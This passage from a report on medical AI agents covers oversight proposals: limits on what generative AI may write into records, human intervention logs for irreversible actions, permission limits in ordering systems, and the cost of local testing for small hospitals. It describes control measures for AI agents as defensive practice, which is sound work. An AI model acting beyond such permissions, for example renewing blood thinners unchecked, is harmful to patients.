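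Other proposals address specific risks. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) recommends limits on what generative AI may write back into records or do by itself. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) recommends that high-risk or irreversible actions trigger human intervention, with a log of who intervened. It also suggests a software module that reviews the agent's decisions on ethical grounds. That module would be a weak check on the potassium problem if it used the same incomplete record as the agent.

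The safest place for such limits is the hospital's ordering system. If the agent's account has no permission to renew blood thinners, patients' safety doesn't depend on the agent recognising a dangerous case. The hospital could also block a second renewal while a test is overdue, which would have stopped the six-month series of renewals after one month.

These proposals are still largely untested. Liu and Liu say researchers must find out whether different people would classify the same action the same way, and how the scheme affects patient care. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said the health systems he talks to are "deeply concerned" about agents in high-risk uses.

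### Whether small hospitals can afford it

A rural hospital with one pharmacist could reasonably object that these oversight practices are designed for larger hospitals. Review time depends on how much the hospital uses the tool, so reviewing 12 drafts a day takes 36 minutes. The main problem is testing, which takes about the same time at a hospital of any size. If two pharmacists each spend five minutes on each of 600 past requests, the test takes 100 hours of staff time. Spread over a year's renewals, that adds 12 seconds per renewal at a clinic that handles 120 a day and two minutes at one that handles 12.

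Hospitals can share much of the work of overseeing AI. AAAiH (2026), an Australian alliance for AI in healthcare, wants national tools and guidelines that every healthcare organisation can use, with independent review of AI governance through existing accreditation. A small hospital may not need a new committee. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* describes a project that monitored its AI system through the institution's existing governance. However, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns in its *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) that smaller organisations may need to set up their own processes.

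A small local test can show whether the tool receives this hospital's blood results, which another hospital's test can't. Fifty past requests are enough to find a broken laboratory link, because it would affect nearly every patient who needs a blood test, though they are far too few to find rare errors. If the hospital can't run even this test, it could limit the tool to hay fever tablets and creams, which would still save its pharmacist time.
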